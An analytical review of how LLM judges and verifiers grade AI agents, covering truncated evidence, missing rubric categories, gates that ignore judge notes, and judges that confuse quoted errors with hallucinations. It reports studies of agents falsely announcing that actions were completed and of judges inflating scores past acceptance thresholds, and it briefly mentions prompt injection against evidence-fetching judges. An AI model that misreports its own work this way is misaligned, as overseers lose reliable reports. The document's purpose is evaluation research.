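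Im proposes splitting the policy into clauses that software can check one at a time. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, did this for a simulated flight-booking desk with 20 rules. Code alone could check 16 of them by examining the tool calls, replies and database, for example to see whether a price was in dollars. The checks for the other four, including whether the customer had explicitly confirmed, initially relied partly on a language model. After comparing the checks with human labels, the team rescored everything with fixed rules. A real airline's policy would probably contain more clauses that are hard to check this way than a policy written for an experiment.

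### Do the graders measure different things?

Im concludes that the four graders measure different properties, rather than all measuring success with varying accuracy. This is clearly true of the boundary check, which tests only whether a write happened, and the state check, which compares the whole result with a reference.

A simpler explanation for the GPT-4.1-mini judge's results is that it measures success badly. If it were tracking policy or commitment instead of the task, it should clearly beat the "always yes" rule on at least one of them, but it beats the rule by only about two points on task and commitment and loses to it on policy. Im attributes the graders' different results to the different information they had. However, GPT-5.6 Sol had the same input as GPT-4.1-mini in the repeat test and agreed with people on the task 13 points more often, so some of the original gap came from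 how well the model used its input.

The best evidence for Im's view comes from another study of tau2-bench, Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), which examined runs in which the agent announced a completed action but the benchmark recorded a failure. Advani tested whether five judge models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek could tell these runs from real successes. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen success, where 0.5 is chance. No judge got above 0.65, even with the full task specification. Three of the judges gave much higher completion scores to runs with confident closing language than to runs in which the agent admitted failure, whatever the real outcome. Removing the closing message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC from 0.58 to 0.64.

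Weaker judges may partly be measuring how finished a conversation sounds. Advani's test is harder than ordinary grading because it selects failures for their misleading wording. But a simple word-frequency classifier trained on labeled runs reached about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen, so the text contained useful signals that the judges didn't use.

Im's practical conclusion survives either explanation: a team can't substitute one grader's pass rate for another's.

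### Other vendors and newer models

All of Im's judges came from OpenAI, and the 98.2% and 56.2% are for one inexpensive model from April 2025. The newest judge Im tested was GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 models. The agents were also old. The exact error rates probably won't hold for a current judge grading a current agent, and more recent studies suggest that even the direction of the errors may change.

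*Legal Research Bench* (2026) compared judges' grades of legal research with expert labels. The Claude and Gemini judges were too strict, with more than three false fails for every false pass. GPT-5.4's errors were nearly balanced, so the benchmark's developers chose it over a Gemini model with slightly higher agreement.

Li's coding results look more like those of Im's judges without the policy, in that the stronger judge made fewer false passes and more false fails. Judges read a bug report and a proposed fix, and Li compared their verdicts with test results for 35 agents. GPT-5 mini accepted a median of 66% of the failed fixes and rejected 13% of the successful ones. The newer GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% and rejected 22%. All judges in the main coding analysis were also more likely to accept failed fixes from stronger agents, so a team that upgrades its agent and judge together may gain less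 grading accuracy than it expects.

Giving a judge more information doesn't reliably help either. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges from several developers, none newer than GPT-5.6 Sol, on planned sequences of tool calls and checked them against a program's score. On the hardest requests, without a reference answer, the large and small judges had similar scores, mostly between 77% and 82%. Showing the reference answer helped some models but lowered the average for GPT-5.4 by 1.5 points and for Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3.9. Gemini seems to have relied on the reference too heavily, since its score on medium and hard requests was the same when the researchers gave it a reference from an unrelated task. The comparison between judging with and without a reference depends partly on the prompt, which told judges without one to start from full marks.

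*SkillForgeBench* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex with a very high reasoning setting, agreed with people on about 96% of 941 decisions, with a kappa of 0.90. It followed rubrics that split each task into separate items, which is easier than giving one verdict on a whole conversation. The result is a good argument for splitting up the question before trying a larger model as the judge. However, the 941 decisions come from one agent's work on 50 tasks, so the result may not hold for agents that fail in other ways.

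Automatic judges still have difficulty detecting harmful actions in otherwise good runs. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges including GPT-5.6 and a Claude Opus model on 292 web-agent runs with expert labels. It reports F1 scores, which combine the share of real cases found with the share of alarms that were correct. The judges scored between 84% and 90% for needless repetition, but only between 27% and 34% for unintended side effects, the category closest to a forbidden write. Only 19 runs had side effects, so the lower scores are rough, but the gap is large.

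Adding a second judge from the same model family may not reveal these errors. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), four OpenAI judges looked for the step where each of 70 runs went wrong, and all four chose the same step in only eight runs. The two GPT-6 judges usually gave the same answers when run again, and they agreed with each other far more often than with GPT-5.5 or the older o3. A team that used only those two would see high agreement and could easily mistake a shared bias for accuracy.

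## Checkers that read a shortened record

Software often shortens the record of a run before a model checks it, because long records cost more to check and may not fit in the model's input. The simplest rules cut the record at a fixed number of characters or messages, whatever the text contains, so they can remove the one line the verdict depends on.

The record was shortened in three parts of Im's experiment: the safeguards that checked database changes during a run, the LLM judge's input, and the packets that the human annotators were to read. The consequences were quite different in each case.

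### Two valid requests that a safeguard rejected

When one of Im's guarded agents drafted a write to the database, a verifier (GPT-4.1-mini with the policy document in its prompt) checked whether the evidence supported it. In the mildest setup, the software only logged a rejection and let the write go ahead. In the next, the agent received the objection and could redraft up to twice, after which the last draft went ahead even if the verifier still rejected it. In the strictest setup, the software blocked any draft that still failed and ended the run by handing the customer to a human.

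The verifier did not see the conversation itself. It saw a digest, which the software built in three steps:

1. Take the 20 most recent messages, including tool results.
2. Keep the first 800 characters of each.
3. If the digest is longer than 6,000 characters, keep only the 8 most recent messages.

Eight messages of 800 characters already exceed 6,000, so a few long tool results are enough to remove the early part of a conversation.

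In one retail run under the strictest setup, the customer asked for a legitimate change to an order. The order lookup returned 1,304 characters, with the order's status at character 950, past the point where the digest cut off. The verifier rejected the draft five times. From the second rejection on, its reason was that the conversation did not confirm the order was pending. The software then blocked the write and ended the run.

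In another retail run, the customer had valid cancellation and return requests, and the agent authenticated the customer early on. Five long tool results then pushed the digest past 6,000 characters, and the window shrank to eight messages that no longer included the authentication. The verifier rejected the requests three times, twice on the grounds that the customer's identity was "not authenticated", and the agent gave up.

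The verifier's objections were true of the digest but false of the conversation. The state check failed both runs, and as a description of the database that was correct, since the customers never got the changes they were entitled to. But the agents had drafted the right writes, so a leaderboard that counted these runs as agent failures would blame the wrong component. (The LLM judge passed both runs.)

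An auditor who read only the transcript of the second run could easily make the same mistake. Im's software kept rejected drafts out of the transcript, so the agent would appear never to have tried to make the changes. Im found the defect through a separate event log, which contained the drafts and the verifier's reasons.

### How much of the retail result this explains

Tool results were longer at the retail desk than at the airline desk, averaging 976 characters compared with 663, and more of them exceeded the 800-character limit (59.4% compared with 27.5%).

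Retail is also where the safeguards seemed to do harm. Im paired each unguarded run with a run of the same task under the strictest setup and scored both with the boundary check. For GPT-4.1 on retail tasks, only the run without safeguards succeeded in 17 pairs, and only the run with them succeeded in 4.

The digest probably caused some of the difference, but the 59.4% doesn't show how much. It counts long tool results, and the text after character 800 will often be irrelevant to the write. Im traced one run for each way of losing evidence and did not measure how many of the other failures had the same cause.

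The difference may also be partly luck. Its p-value was 0.03 before Im corrected for making eight comparisons and 0.24 after. In a separate check, Im ran the 50 airline tasks once with the benchmark's own agent and once through the safeguard software with every safeguard off. The outcome differed on 14 tasks, seven in each direction, so paired runs often have different outcomes even without a verifier.

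Another possible explanation is that the safeguards had almost nothing to prevent in retail, because nearly all the forbidden writes were at the airline desk. Any verifier that sometimes rejects valid requests would do more harm than good in retail, whether it lacked evidence or misread it.

A direct test would be to give the verifier the full record for every draft it rejected and count how many it then accepts. Im reported the results as planned, without repairing the verifier and rerunning the experiment. The traces are public, so someone else could do this test without paying for new runs.

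### The packets for the human annotators

An audit of the annotators' packets found that the software used to prepare them had also cut tool results. Im fixed the software and regenerated every packet before labeling began.

The catch was timely because faulty packets, like the archived action lists that Liu examined, could have led both annotators to the same mistakes. The judge's input also had shortened tool results, so the human labels might have confirmed some of the judge's errors. A simple precaution is to compare the length of each tool result in a packet with its length in the original log.

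### Judges that read 120 runs in full

The shortened transcript was an obvious suspect for the judge's many false passes too, but the basic judge and the policy judge still passed nearly all the forbidden writes when Im gave them full records. The same test covered all 120 labeled runs, with the same model, prompts and voting rule as before. (The prompt had told the judge all along that it was reading the full transcript, which was now true.)

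Of the 120 transcripts, 57 exceeded the original limit of 12,000 characters, and the longest had 26,195. Yet the change in input moved agreement with the human labels by at most two percentage points on any of the three questions, and none of the changes was statistically significant. In the whole test, which cost 64 cents, the basic judge changed its verdict on eight runs, five of them from fail to pass, and the policy judge changed five verdicts, four of them from fail to pass.

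Missing text mattered much more in the two retail runs, although the verifier and the judges used the same model. This is probably because the verifier required positive confirmation before it allowed a write, so a missing fact led to a rejection. The judges passed nearly every run whatever the evidence, so missing text could change little. Im didn't test this explanation. If it is right, the result rules out truncation as the cause of these judges' errors but doesn't show that truncation is harmless, because a judge that makes better use of the evidence would be affected more when some of it is missing. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol might be such a judge, but Im gave it only full transcripts.

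Auditors should therefore test whether missing evidence caused the checker's disagreements with the human labels. They should restore the cut text, change nothing else, and see whether the verdicts move toward those labels.

### A product photo that the later stages never saw

Evidence can also disappear when software turns pictures into text. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested web agents on 220 tasks on real English and Korean websites. Each task comes with a human-written list of facts the agent should have checked, to help determine whether its answer rested on evidence it had seen or only sounded plausible.

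Their judge first writes down the text and visual details in each screenshot. It then matches the agent's claims and the facts on the list to entries in this catalog. Finally, it gives a verdict using only those matched entries. Evidence can therefore be lost in either of the first two steps, and the later steps cannot recover it from the screenshots.

In one run, an agent recommended a piece of furniture on the shopping site Chairish and mentioned its round tabletop and slim legs. The product photo showed both, and the human annotator marked the answer as fully supported. But the first step had left those details out of the catalog, and the judge got the run wrong with all three models that Nam and colleagues tried, from the Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, so a majority vote among them would also have been wrong. The instructions for the first step may have contributed, since they call for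 the contents of product photos but also prioritize text and forbid long image descriptions.

Missing evidence explains only part of a second disagreement. An agent had to use photos to choose a family-friendly recreation area, and it claimed they showed a child playing in the sand. The human verdict was that the agent had looked at the photos but claimed more than they supported. The GPT and Gemini judges, whose catalogs contained no photos, ruled that the agent had not seen the required evidence at all. The Qwen judge accepted the unsupported claims. Restoring the photos might help the GPT and Gemini judges, but it wouldn't obviously help Qwen.

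In a third case, the judges disagreed about how much evidence was enough. The agent used a weather site's search box and correctly answered that Oklahoma City had no active storm warning. The annotator and the GPT judge accepted this, while the Qwen and Gemini judges failed the run because the agent had not opened the city's alerts page. A longer record would not help here, because the judges need a clearer rule about what counts as checking.

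Overall, the Qwen judge agreed with the human annotators on 115 of 126 runs. Six of the 11 mismatches were on tasks that depend on visual cues, where one would expect extraction errors, but Nam and colleagues don't report how many of the 11 came from such errors.

### Judges that fetch their own evidence

One remedy is to let the judge inspect the agent's work directly. Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) named this approach in *Agent-as-a-Judge*. They gave three coding agents 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements, and built a judge agent that could inspect the resulting work. It agreed with the consensus of three human experts on about 90% of requirements, compared with about 70% for an ordinary LLM judge.

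The 70% agreement is worse than it sounds. The experts found only about 37% of the individual requirements met, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with them about 63% of the time. The improvement to 90% is therefore large, but it comes from one kind of task, and the coding agents all ran on GPT-4o, which is now very old.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea more broadly, on 516 recorded runs in web search, file and database work, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, the team repeated the agent's recorded actions to rebuild the environment as the agent had left it, then let the judge explore it with tools. Access to tools and environments raised the average F1 score by 0.13, but only to 0.72. Even that score may overstate how well the method works, because the team removed search tasks whose answers change quickly and office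 tasks whose final state was unstable. Rebuilding an environment can also go wrong, as Liu's telecom example showed.

A verifier with a lookup tool could probably have avoided the first retail error by looking up the order again and reading its status, provided the new result was not also cut at 800 characters. The second error would have been harder to avoid this way because the authentication happened in the conversation. The verifier would have had to recognize that it needed to search the transcript, and then search it.

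A judge can also go wrong by looking something up after the run. Whether the policy allowed a cancellation depends on the order's status before the agent acted, but the final database shows the order as already cancelled. On a website, the judge may similarly find a fact that was not there when the agent visited, or that the agent never looked at. Nam and colleagues avoid this by giving their judge only the screenshots from the original run.

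A judge that fetches evidence can also fail in new ways. You et al. point out that it can check the wrong claim, retrieve weak evidence or misread what a tool returns. It may then give a wrong verdict that looks well supported. If it stores its findings, an early mistake can affect later verdicts. A file or web page might contain instructions aimed at the judge, an attack called prompt injection. A judge whose tools can write to the database might change the state it is supposed to check, so it should normally have read-only access.

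You et al. also compared judges of this type with ordinary ones on three shared benchmarks and found no consistent advantage. This is weak evidence against fetching, because judges on those benchmarks choose between two fixed responses and rarely need to look anything up.

### The case for giving a judge less

*AI Evals*, a guide by instructors who have taught evaluation to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, recommends that each judge look for one kind of failure and receive only the parts of the record it needs for that. The guide warns that irrelevant text can make a judge's verdicts worse, but it also lists missing context as a common reason why judges and people disagree. To decide what to include, it recommends removing one piece of information at a time and comparing the verdicts with human labels. For records too long for the judge's input, it suggests a search tool, but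 only as a last resort, since the tool adds cost and complexity.

Nam and colleagues have some evidence for selecting what a judge reads. They kept the judge model and the runs the same and changed only the form of the input. The figures show agreement with human labels by the length of the run:

| Input to the judge | 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted text | 89% | 97% | 89% |
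| All screenshots, at reduced size | 72% | 64% | 68% |
| Groups of eight screenshots, plus previously extracted text | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Groups of eight screenshots only | 63% | 58% | 58% |

The extraction step lost the furniture photo, but it made the judge much more accurate overall. The screenshot versions lost evidence too, because shrinking an image blurs its details and splitting a run into groups separates screens that belong together. The table therefore compares ways of reducing a record, and the best one selected evidence by its content.

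Im's digest selected text by its position in the record. For a retail order, the software could instead have extracted the order's status, the authentication result and the customer's confirmation, and passed these to the verifier in full. That would probably take fewer characters than the digest did. But someone would have to know in advance which facts matter, and a verifier that receives only those facts can't detect a problem that appears only elsewhere in the record.

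## An ordering agent whose judge saw faults that the score left out

A judge can also record a fault in a run without affecting the result, because the software ignores what it wrote. This seems to have happened at Lumivate, a company with an ordering agent for food and drink brands in Southeast Asia. *Catching One in Five*, by Zhang, Wang and Lei of Lumivate, compares the agent's automatic grades with the faults that reviewers found in its transcripts.

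The agent searches a menu, fills a cart, answers product questions and places the order once the customer explicitly confirms it. The version in the study serves a Singapore coffee brand whose customers write in English, Mandarin or a mixture. A test program generated each conversation by choosing a language, a length of five to nine customer messages, and a type of scenario, such as a large group order or a cancellation.

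### How the scores, the notes and the gate were wired

The judge gave a pass or fail and a written reason on each of three axes (intent, brand voice and personalization), and it could also note a suspected bug.

When the judge scored a run as failing on any axis, the software recorded the case in a ledger of faults. A case that recurred became a permanent test for that fault. The bug notes went into the log.

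A separate verdict, the gate, determined what shipped. Zhang and colleagues confirmed in the code that the gate failed a run only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed rule about a single turn. An agent could therefore fail every axis in every conversation and still pass.

The gate did detect hangs. In an earlier set of 381 runs, it failed 121, all because the agent had returned no response. It failed none of the 220 runs in a later set, so across all 601 runs the fixed rules caught nothing except missing responses.

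### Patterns, defects and runs

Recall is the share of real faults that a detector finds, so it depends on how reviewers count the real faults. The reviewers counted defects in some batches and patterns in others. A defect is one distinct fault, while a pattern is a kind of fault that recurs across several runs, scenarios or languages.

| Batch | What reviewers found | What the automatic system caught |
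|---|---|---|
| Runs 166–196 | 9 patterns | 2 of the 9 patterns |
| Runs 166–265 | 23 defects, and 7 more patterns | None of the 23 defects; the gate failed none of the 100 runs |
| Runs 1–160 of a newer set | 85 confirmed issues, and 14 more patterns | No recall figure |

The 2 of 9 is a recall of 22%, with a confidence interval from 6% to 55%. Zhang and colleagues also give about 18% for patterns pooled across batches, but only as a rough guide. The 0 of 23 is a recall for defects, so averaging it with the 22% would be meaningless. The study doesn't report how many of the 100 runs contained a defect, so the 0 of 100 isn't a recall.

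The 22% and the 0% probably also describe different detectors. Going by the run numbers, the smaller batch is part of the larger one, in which the gate failed nothing, so the gate can't have caught the two patterns in the smaller batch. Those patterns most likely came from the ledger, which records low scores from the judge.

The study also doesn't make clear how the 23 defects were found. It says reviewers confirmed them "in the ledger", and elsewhere it calls the ledger the judge's own output. If this is the same ledger, the judge's low scores had already identified those cases, and only the gate missed them.

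### What the judge wrote down

The best evidence about the judge itself comes from the 220 later runs. It wrote a bug note on 125 of them, or 57%. Zhang and colleagues sorted the notes by keyword and compared each with the axis under which the judge had filed the problem:

| Subject of the note | Notes | Filed under brand voice | Failed by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation and other guardrails | 105 | 104 | 0 |
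| Cart contents or other state | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Tone or brand voice | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Product knowledge or tools | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 5 | 0 |

Of the 114 notes about confirmation or the cart, 113 ended up under brand voice. This makes the faults hard to find, because a developer looking for cart errors has no reason to search complaints about tone.

Zhang and colleagues name three causes for the missed faults: the evidence is spread over several turns, the rubric has no suitable category, and the gate does not use the rubric scores. They attribute most of the misses to the rubric and the gate. The gate alone is enough to explain the shipping verdict, since even a perfect judge with a perfect rubric would not have changed it. The other two causes affect which faults the judge can detect and how it records them, and they would remain even if the gate used the scores.

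### "Just confirm my order"

A grader can see some faults in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language, but can find others only by comparing turns. *SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) describes these cross-turn faults as cases where a reply looks acceptable alone but the conversation as a whole is wrong.

In one of the ordering conversations, the customer asks for the total for a flat white, then asks how much caffeine it has and whether it is stronger than a latte. The next message is "ok cool, just confirm my order".

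That order is the one under discussion before the two caffeine questions. The agent has to find it again, check that the cart still holds the flat white at the quoted price, and place the order. It might instead reply that there is nothing to confirm, order the latte, or charge a different total. In the last two cases, its final message could be the same as a correct agent's, so a grader must compare the earlier quote and the cart with the order the agent placed to detect the mistake.

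Zhang and colleagues print only the customer's messages, so readers can't see exactly what the agent did. They classify the fault as a broken reference to an earlier proposal and report that the judge recorded no failure.

In another conversation, the customer asks what is in the cart, then announces a dairy allergy and says "go ahead and confirm anyway". Whether confirming is dangerous depends on what the cart contains, which the customer's last message doesn't reveal. The judge filed this type of scenario under brand voice too. (Two careful people might also disagree about whether the agent should obey, warn the customer first or refuse.)

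Zhang and colleagues rate the judge's detection as "medium" for an invented statistic or a wrong language, and between "low" and almost none for faults that span several turns. A wrong price also rates "low", even though it appears in a single reply, because checking it requires the cart data from the tools. They give no counts to support these ratings, and the "very low" rating for confirmation faults seems inconsistent with the 105 notes on that subject.

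It is also unclear how much the judge read. According to the description of the setup, it scored the transcript, but according to the explanation of its failures, it scored only the last reply. If it had the whole transcript, the study's explanation, "wrong unit of judgement", is weaker.

Shil and Samui tested how much the earlier turns help by asking GPT-4o to rate replies with and without the preceding conversation. The history raised its average F1 score for detecting contradictions and drift from 47.8% to 60.4%, but a judge that has the history can still miss a lot. The size of the gain is uncertain because the test used only six conversations, which Shil and Samui constructed for it. The judge without the history did better than one might expect, perhaps because some of the contradictions were also factually false.

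### Faults without a category

Reviewers identified 30 patterns across the three batches. The judge's rubric had no axis for 15 of them: eight about keeping track of the cart and the order, three about guardrails such as the confirmation step, two about recovering from a problem, and two about safety. The other 15 concerned brand voice, which had its own axis, or knowledge and tools, which the intent axis partly covered.

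*The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that an evaluator can't apply a criterion that its rubric lacks. In its notes, the ordering judge described faults that the rubric didn't cover, but its scores didn't reflect them.

Such a gap is easy to overlook when writing a rubric. *RubricCraft* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a column of totals in a spreadsheet. The rubric checks that the column exists, that the sums are right and that the other sheets are unchanged. Two attempts get the same score, although only one has totals that update when someone edits the figures. Nobody would notice the omission from the rubric alone, but comparing the two attempts makes it obvious. Lumivate found its missing categories in much the same way, by reviewing transcripts.

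Software can suggest missing criteria, but picking out the important ones is harder. Karkehabadi and colleagues had a model generate criteria for reviewing documents in company mergers and similar work. The full list covered 87.6% of the criteria in rubrics written by senior professionals. When the software had to choose 60 criteria without seeing those rubrics, coverage fell to 34.9%. These figures are rough because they come from four tasks and a model decided which criteria matched. Still, a team that asked a model what its rubric lacked might well overlook "cart state" in a long list of suggestions.

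Adding the category might not be enough either. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of conversations, with a single planted fault in one conversation of each pair. A judge got credit only if it chose the better conversation, identified the faulty turn and picked the right type of fault from a list of seven. The weaker judges tended to put the faults into one category, even though the correct one was on the list.

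The ordering judge may have had the same tendency. When a customer confirms an order and the agent then fails to place it, that seems closer to a failure of intent than of brand voice, depending on how the rubric defines the two. The judge did use the intent category elsewhere, for 28 of the ledger's 74 entries, compared with 43 for brand voice.

### When the score doesn't follow the note

A judge can give a score that doesn't match its own findings, even when the rubric has the right category. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), which proposes a machine-readable format for research, tests an auditor built with Anthropic's software. The researchers planted errors in 23 research records, including claims for an approach that the record listed as a dead end. The auditor flagged this error as critical in 22 of the 23 records but didn't lower the corresponding score as far as the rubric required.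 In 17 records, it also rounded its average up just enough to reach the threshold for acceptance.

*RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes two similar cases in the grading of students' mathematics. In both, the judge identified the student's key error but gave a higher mark than the expert had.

*The Last Human-Written Paper* suggests that the judge should only list its findings, and that ordinary code should calculate the verdict from them. This would stop the judge from calling a fault critical and then passing the work anyway. It would also make every false finding count toward the verdict.

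That could be a serious problem for the ordering agent, because a gate that failed every run with a bug note would have failed 57% of the 220 runs, and nobody measured how many of the notes were right. Two people who read 80 of the test conversations without seeing the judge's output flagged 15 and 9 of them. Even at the higher rate, only about 41 of the 220 runs would contain a fault that a person would flag, and at least two thirds of the judge's 125 notes would be false alarms. This estimate is rough, because the two samples may differ and people miss faults too, but it is a reason to doubt the study's claim that the judge usually noticed the real defects. The keyword sorting can't resolve this doubt, because it shows what a note was about, not whether it was true.

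### Is "judge recall" the right name?

Zhang and colleagues state openly that "judge recall" in their headline refers to the gate. It is still a misleading name. The gate would have missed the same faults with the best judge in the world, or with no judge at all. The confidence interval around the 0 of 23, which runs up to 14%, is misleading too. It suggests that a larger sample might have turned up a few catches, but a fault that neither stops the agent nor breaks a fixed rule can never fail the gate. (A gate that flags nothing also gives a statistical correction nothing to work with.)

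"Gate recall" would be an accurate term. To measure the judge's recall, someone would have to check, for each fault that people confirmed, whether the judge's notes or scores for that run described it.

The study's evidence about the wiring is its most solid, because it comes from code and logs, while the counts of human findings are weaker. All the data come from one company's study of its own product, with one unnamed judge model. The test program deliberately favored difficult conversations, such as cancellations and complicated dietary requests, which produce more cross-turn faults than ordinary orders. The judge's scores might therefore look better on real customers' conversations.

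A single analyst reviewed the batch with the 23 defects. In the newer set of runs, a second stage tried to refute each of the 147 suspected issues, and only 85 remained. The study describes this review as "human-in-the-loop" and the verifier as "prompted" to refute findings, which suggests that language models did some of the reviewing. If so, 14 of the 30 patterns are not purely human findings.

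Zhang and colleagues argue that errors in the human labels could not have created the gap between reviewers and judge. Such errors can create a gap, because an analyst who records a fault that isn't there makes the judge's recall look worse. They don't change the gate's result, though, since it would have caught none of the defects whether 13 or 23 were real.

They propose two repairs but have tested neither. One is to give the judge the state of the conversation at each turn, including the cart before and after, the open proposal and any allergies. The other is to add the four missing categories and connect them to the gate. They predict that adding the categories would mostly fix the labels by itself, but that the judge would need the extra state to find many more cross-turn faults. Testing this would require a batch of human-labeled runs, which would also show how many of the judge's notes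 were correct.

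## A judge that counted quoted errors as hallucinations

A judge with a clear instruction and all the evidence it needs can still mislabel runs if the instruction tests for the wrong thing. In June 2026 Carson Rodrigues published a preprint arguing that AI agents working as a team hallucinate more when they share everything with each other. The revised version of November 2026, *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, withdraws that claim. The judge had counted agents as hallucinating when they pointed out each other's mistakes.

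### Three agents plan a trip

In the main task, a planner writes a day-by-day itinerary, a booking agent handles flights, hotel and transport, and an advisor covers weather, dining and local conditions. Six reference facts, such as the destination, the airport and the dates, define the correct trip. Rodrigues planted errors in what the agents were told, including a wrong destination, so that teammates had conflicting information. There are eight travel scenarios and five in which a similar team plans software work.

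The experiment compared protocols for communication between agents. Under No-Sync, the agents did not synchronize what they knew, while under Full-Broadcast, each agent sent its updates to all the others. Other protocols shared information more selectively. A judge read the agents' outputs and flagged any statement that conflicted with a reference fact. The hallucination rate was based on these flags.

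In the preprint, the rate on the travel task rose from 0.492 without synchronization to 0.658 with broadcasting. Rodrigues called this contamination, meaning that one agent's false belief had spread to the rest. Broadcasting did no harm on the software task, and Rodrigues had a sensible explanation for that too: a wrong destination leads to the wrong airport and then the wrong weather, whereas an error in a software plan tends not to cause others. The preprint warned that contaminated agents might book non-refundable flights to the wrong city.

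### One sentence, two meanings

In an invented example, the trip is to Lisbon but the booking agent has been told Osaka. The planner receives the booking agent's update and writes, "The booking agent has us flying to Osaka, but the trip is to Lisbon, so I've kept the Lisbon itinerary."

A good teammate should report an error like this. But a judge that compares the text with the fact "the destination is Lisbon" flags the mention of Osaka as a conflict. It would also flag a planner that wrote "Day 1: arrive in Osaka", so the score doesn't distinguish catching the error from adopting it. A planner that ignored the update or silently corrected it would score better than the one that reported it.

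The judge's instruction was to check whether the text conflicted with a fact, but Rodrigues wanted to know whether the agent believed something false. A judge shouldn't have to guess that Rodrigues meant the second question. One could still argue that the judge misread the sentence, since the booking agent did have them flying to Osaka, and perhaps a very careful judge would have let it pass.

Philosophers call this the difference between using words and mentioning them, and language models have also confused the two outside agent teams. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested models on replies that quote a hateful or false claim in order to reject it. GPT-4 mistook the quoted claim for the writer's own in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. In content moderation, it wrongly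 classified as harmful 15.8% of the replies where it had missed the distinction, compared with 4.5% of those where it had got it right. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors.

### Why the error doesn't cancel out

Rodrigues separates two ways in which a wrong value can appear in an output. The output asserts the value if it states it as its own view or plans around it. It attributes the value if it only reports what another agent, message or record says. An output that does both counts as asserting, so each fact gets a single label and the rates add up:

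mention rate = asserted rate + attributed rate.

A contradiction judge measures something close to the mention rate. Write M, A and R for the mention, asserted and attributed rates, B for broadcasting and N for no synchronization. The comparison between the two protocols is then

M_B − M_N = (A_B − A_N) + (R_B − R_N).

The first bracket is the effect on hallucination, and the second is bias. If agents quoted their teammates' errors equally often under both protocols, the second bracket would be zero and the comparison would be fair, even though both hallucination rates were too high. Many people rely on this assumption of equal bias when they use a rough grader to compare two systems.

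It fails here because an agent can't report a message that it never received. Without synchronization, a planner that gets all six facts right mentions no wrong values, so its hallucination rate is 0. With broadcasting, the same planner receives messages naming Osaka and the Osaka airport and reports both as mistakes. Its hallucination rate is then two out of six, or 33%, even though no agent has adopted an error.

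The judge's overall accuracy would not show that it makes far more mistakes on broadcast runs than on runs without synchronization. Someone who checked its labels only on runs without synchronization would underestimate its errors on the broadcast runs, so grader error has to be measured separately for each system being compared.

### The re-score

An unpublished revision of the experiment had kept the agents' outputs. The original judge had found a large effect there too: the hallucination rate rose from 0.289 to 0.554, an increase of 0.265 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.225 to 0.305. Rodrigues had three new judges, from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, label each fact in 1,832 of these outputs as asserted wrong, attributed, asserted correct or absent. The majority label counted. The table gives the change from No-Sync to Full-Broadcast:

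| Agents and task | Original judge | Mentioned | Attributed | Asserted (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, travel | +0.2650 | +0.1996 | +0.2204 | −0.0208 (−0.0458 to +0.0041) |
| Llama 3.3 70B, travel | +0.2266 | +0.1922 | +0.1901 | +0.0021 (−0.0446 to +0.0488) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, software | +0.0510 | −0.0016 | +0.0484 | −0.0500 (−0.1033 to +0.0033) |

On the travel task, broadcasting made agents mention wrong values much more often but had no detectable effect on how often they asserted them. The clearest evidence comes from the outputs of teammates who heard the wrong destination. With Haiku agents, 49 of 50 outputs attributed the destination to another source, and the judges' majority found none that asserted it. With Llama agents, 2 of 40 outputs asserted it.

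Rodrigues concludes that reported errors account for nearly all of the Haiku travel effect, which is true of the effect on mentions. But the rise in attributed values is about 83% of the original judge's 0.265, so the original judge seems to have flagged some other things more often under broadcasting.

The null result on assertions is also less firm than it may look in the table, because it rests on only 10 Full-Broadcast trials with Haiku and 8 with Llama. Rodrigues tested whether the Haiku effect was small enough to ignore and found that it was, but chose the cutoff of 0.0663 (a quarter of the original effect) after the result was known.

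Rodrigues checked that the asserted score could rise, because a score that never moves would also show no effect. Teams with planted errors scored 0.12 higher than teams without them, which scored only 0.005. This shows that the judges notice when an agent states a wrong value from its own instructions, but not that they would notice contamination, where a teammate picks up the value.

### Newer trials gave mixed results

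In November Rodrigues added more runs, all with Claude models as judges. These are some of the changes from No-Sync to Full-Broadcast on the travel task:

| Agents | How a label was decided | Mentioned | Asserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, saved outputs | Opus 5.5, claim by claim | +0.144 | −0.016 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, saved outputs | Opus 5.5, claim by claim | +0.138 | +0.044 |
| Haiku 4.5, 40 new trials per protocol | Haiku and Sonnet must agree | +0.056 | −0.051 |
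| Haiku 4.5, 40 new trials per protocol | Haiku or Sonnet is enough | +0.154 | +0.016 |
| Opus 5.5, 16 new trials per protocol | Opus 5.5 | +0.228 | −0.138 |

Mentions rose in every row, but whether assertions rose or fell depended on the agent and on the rule for combining judges. In the 40 new Haiku trials, broadcasting lowered the asserted rate if both judges had to agree and raised it slightly if one was enough. Both intervals exclude zero. Rodrigues had committed in advance to the less favorable reading in such a case, and so doesn't claim a null result for these trials.

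The two rules differ only on facts that one judge labeled as asserted and the other did not. Subtracting one row from the other shows that these disagreements were about 7 percentage points more common under broadcasting. That makes sense, because an output that discusses two candidate destinations is harder to classify than one that mentions only Lisbon. The judges are therefore least dependable under broadcasting, which is the condition where the answer matters.

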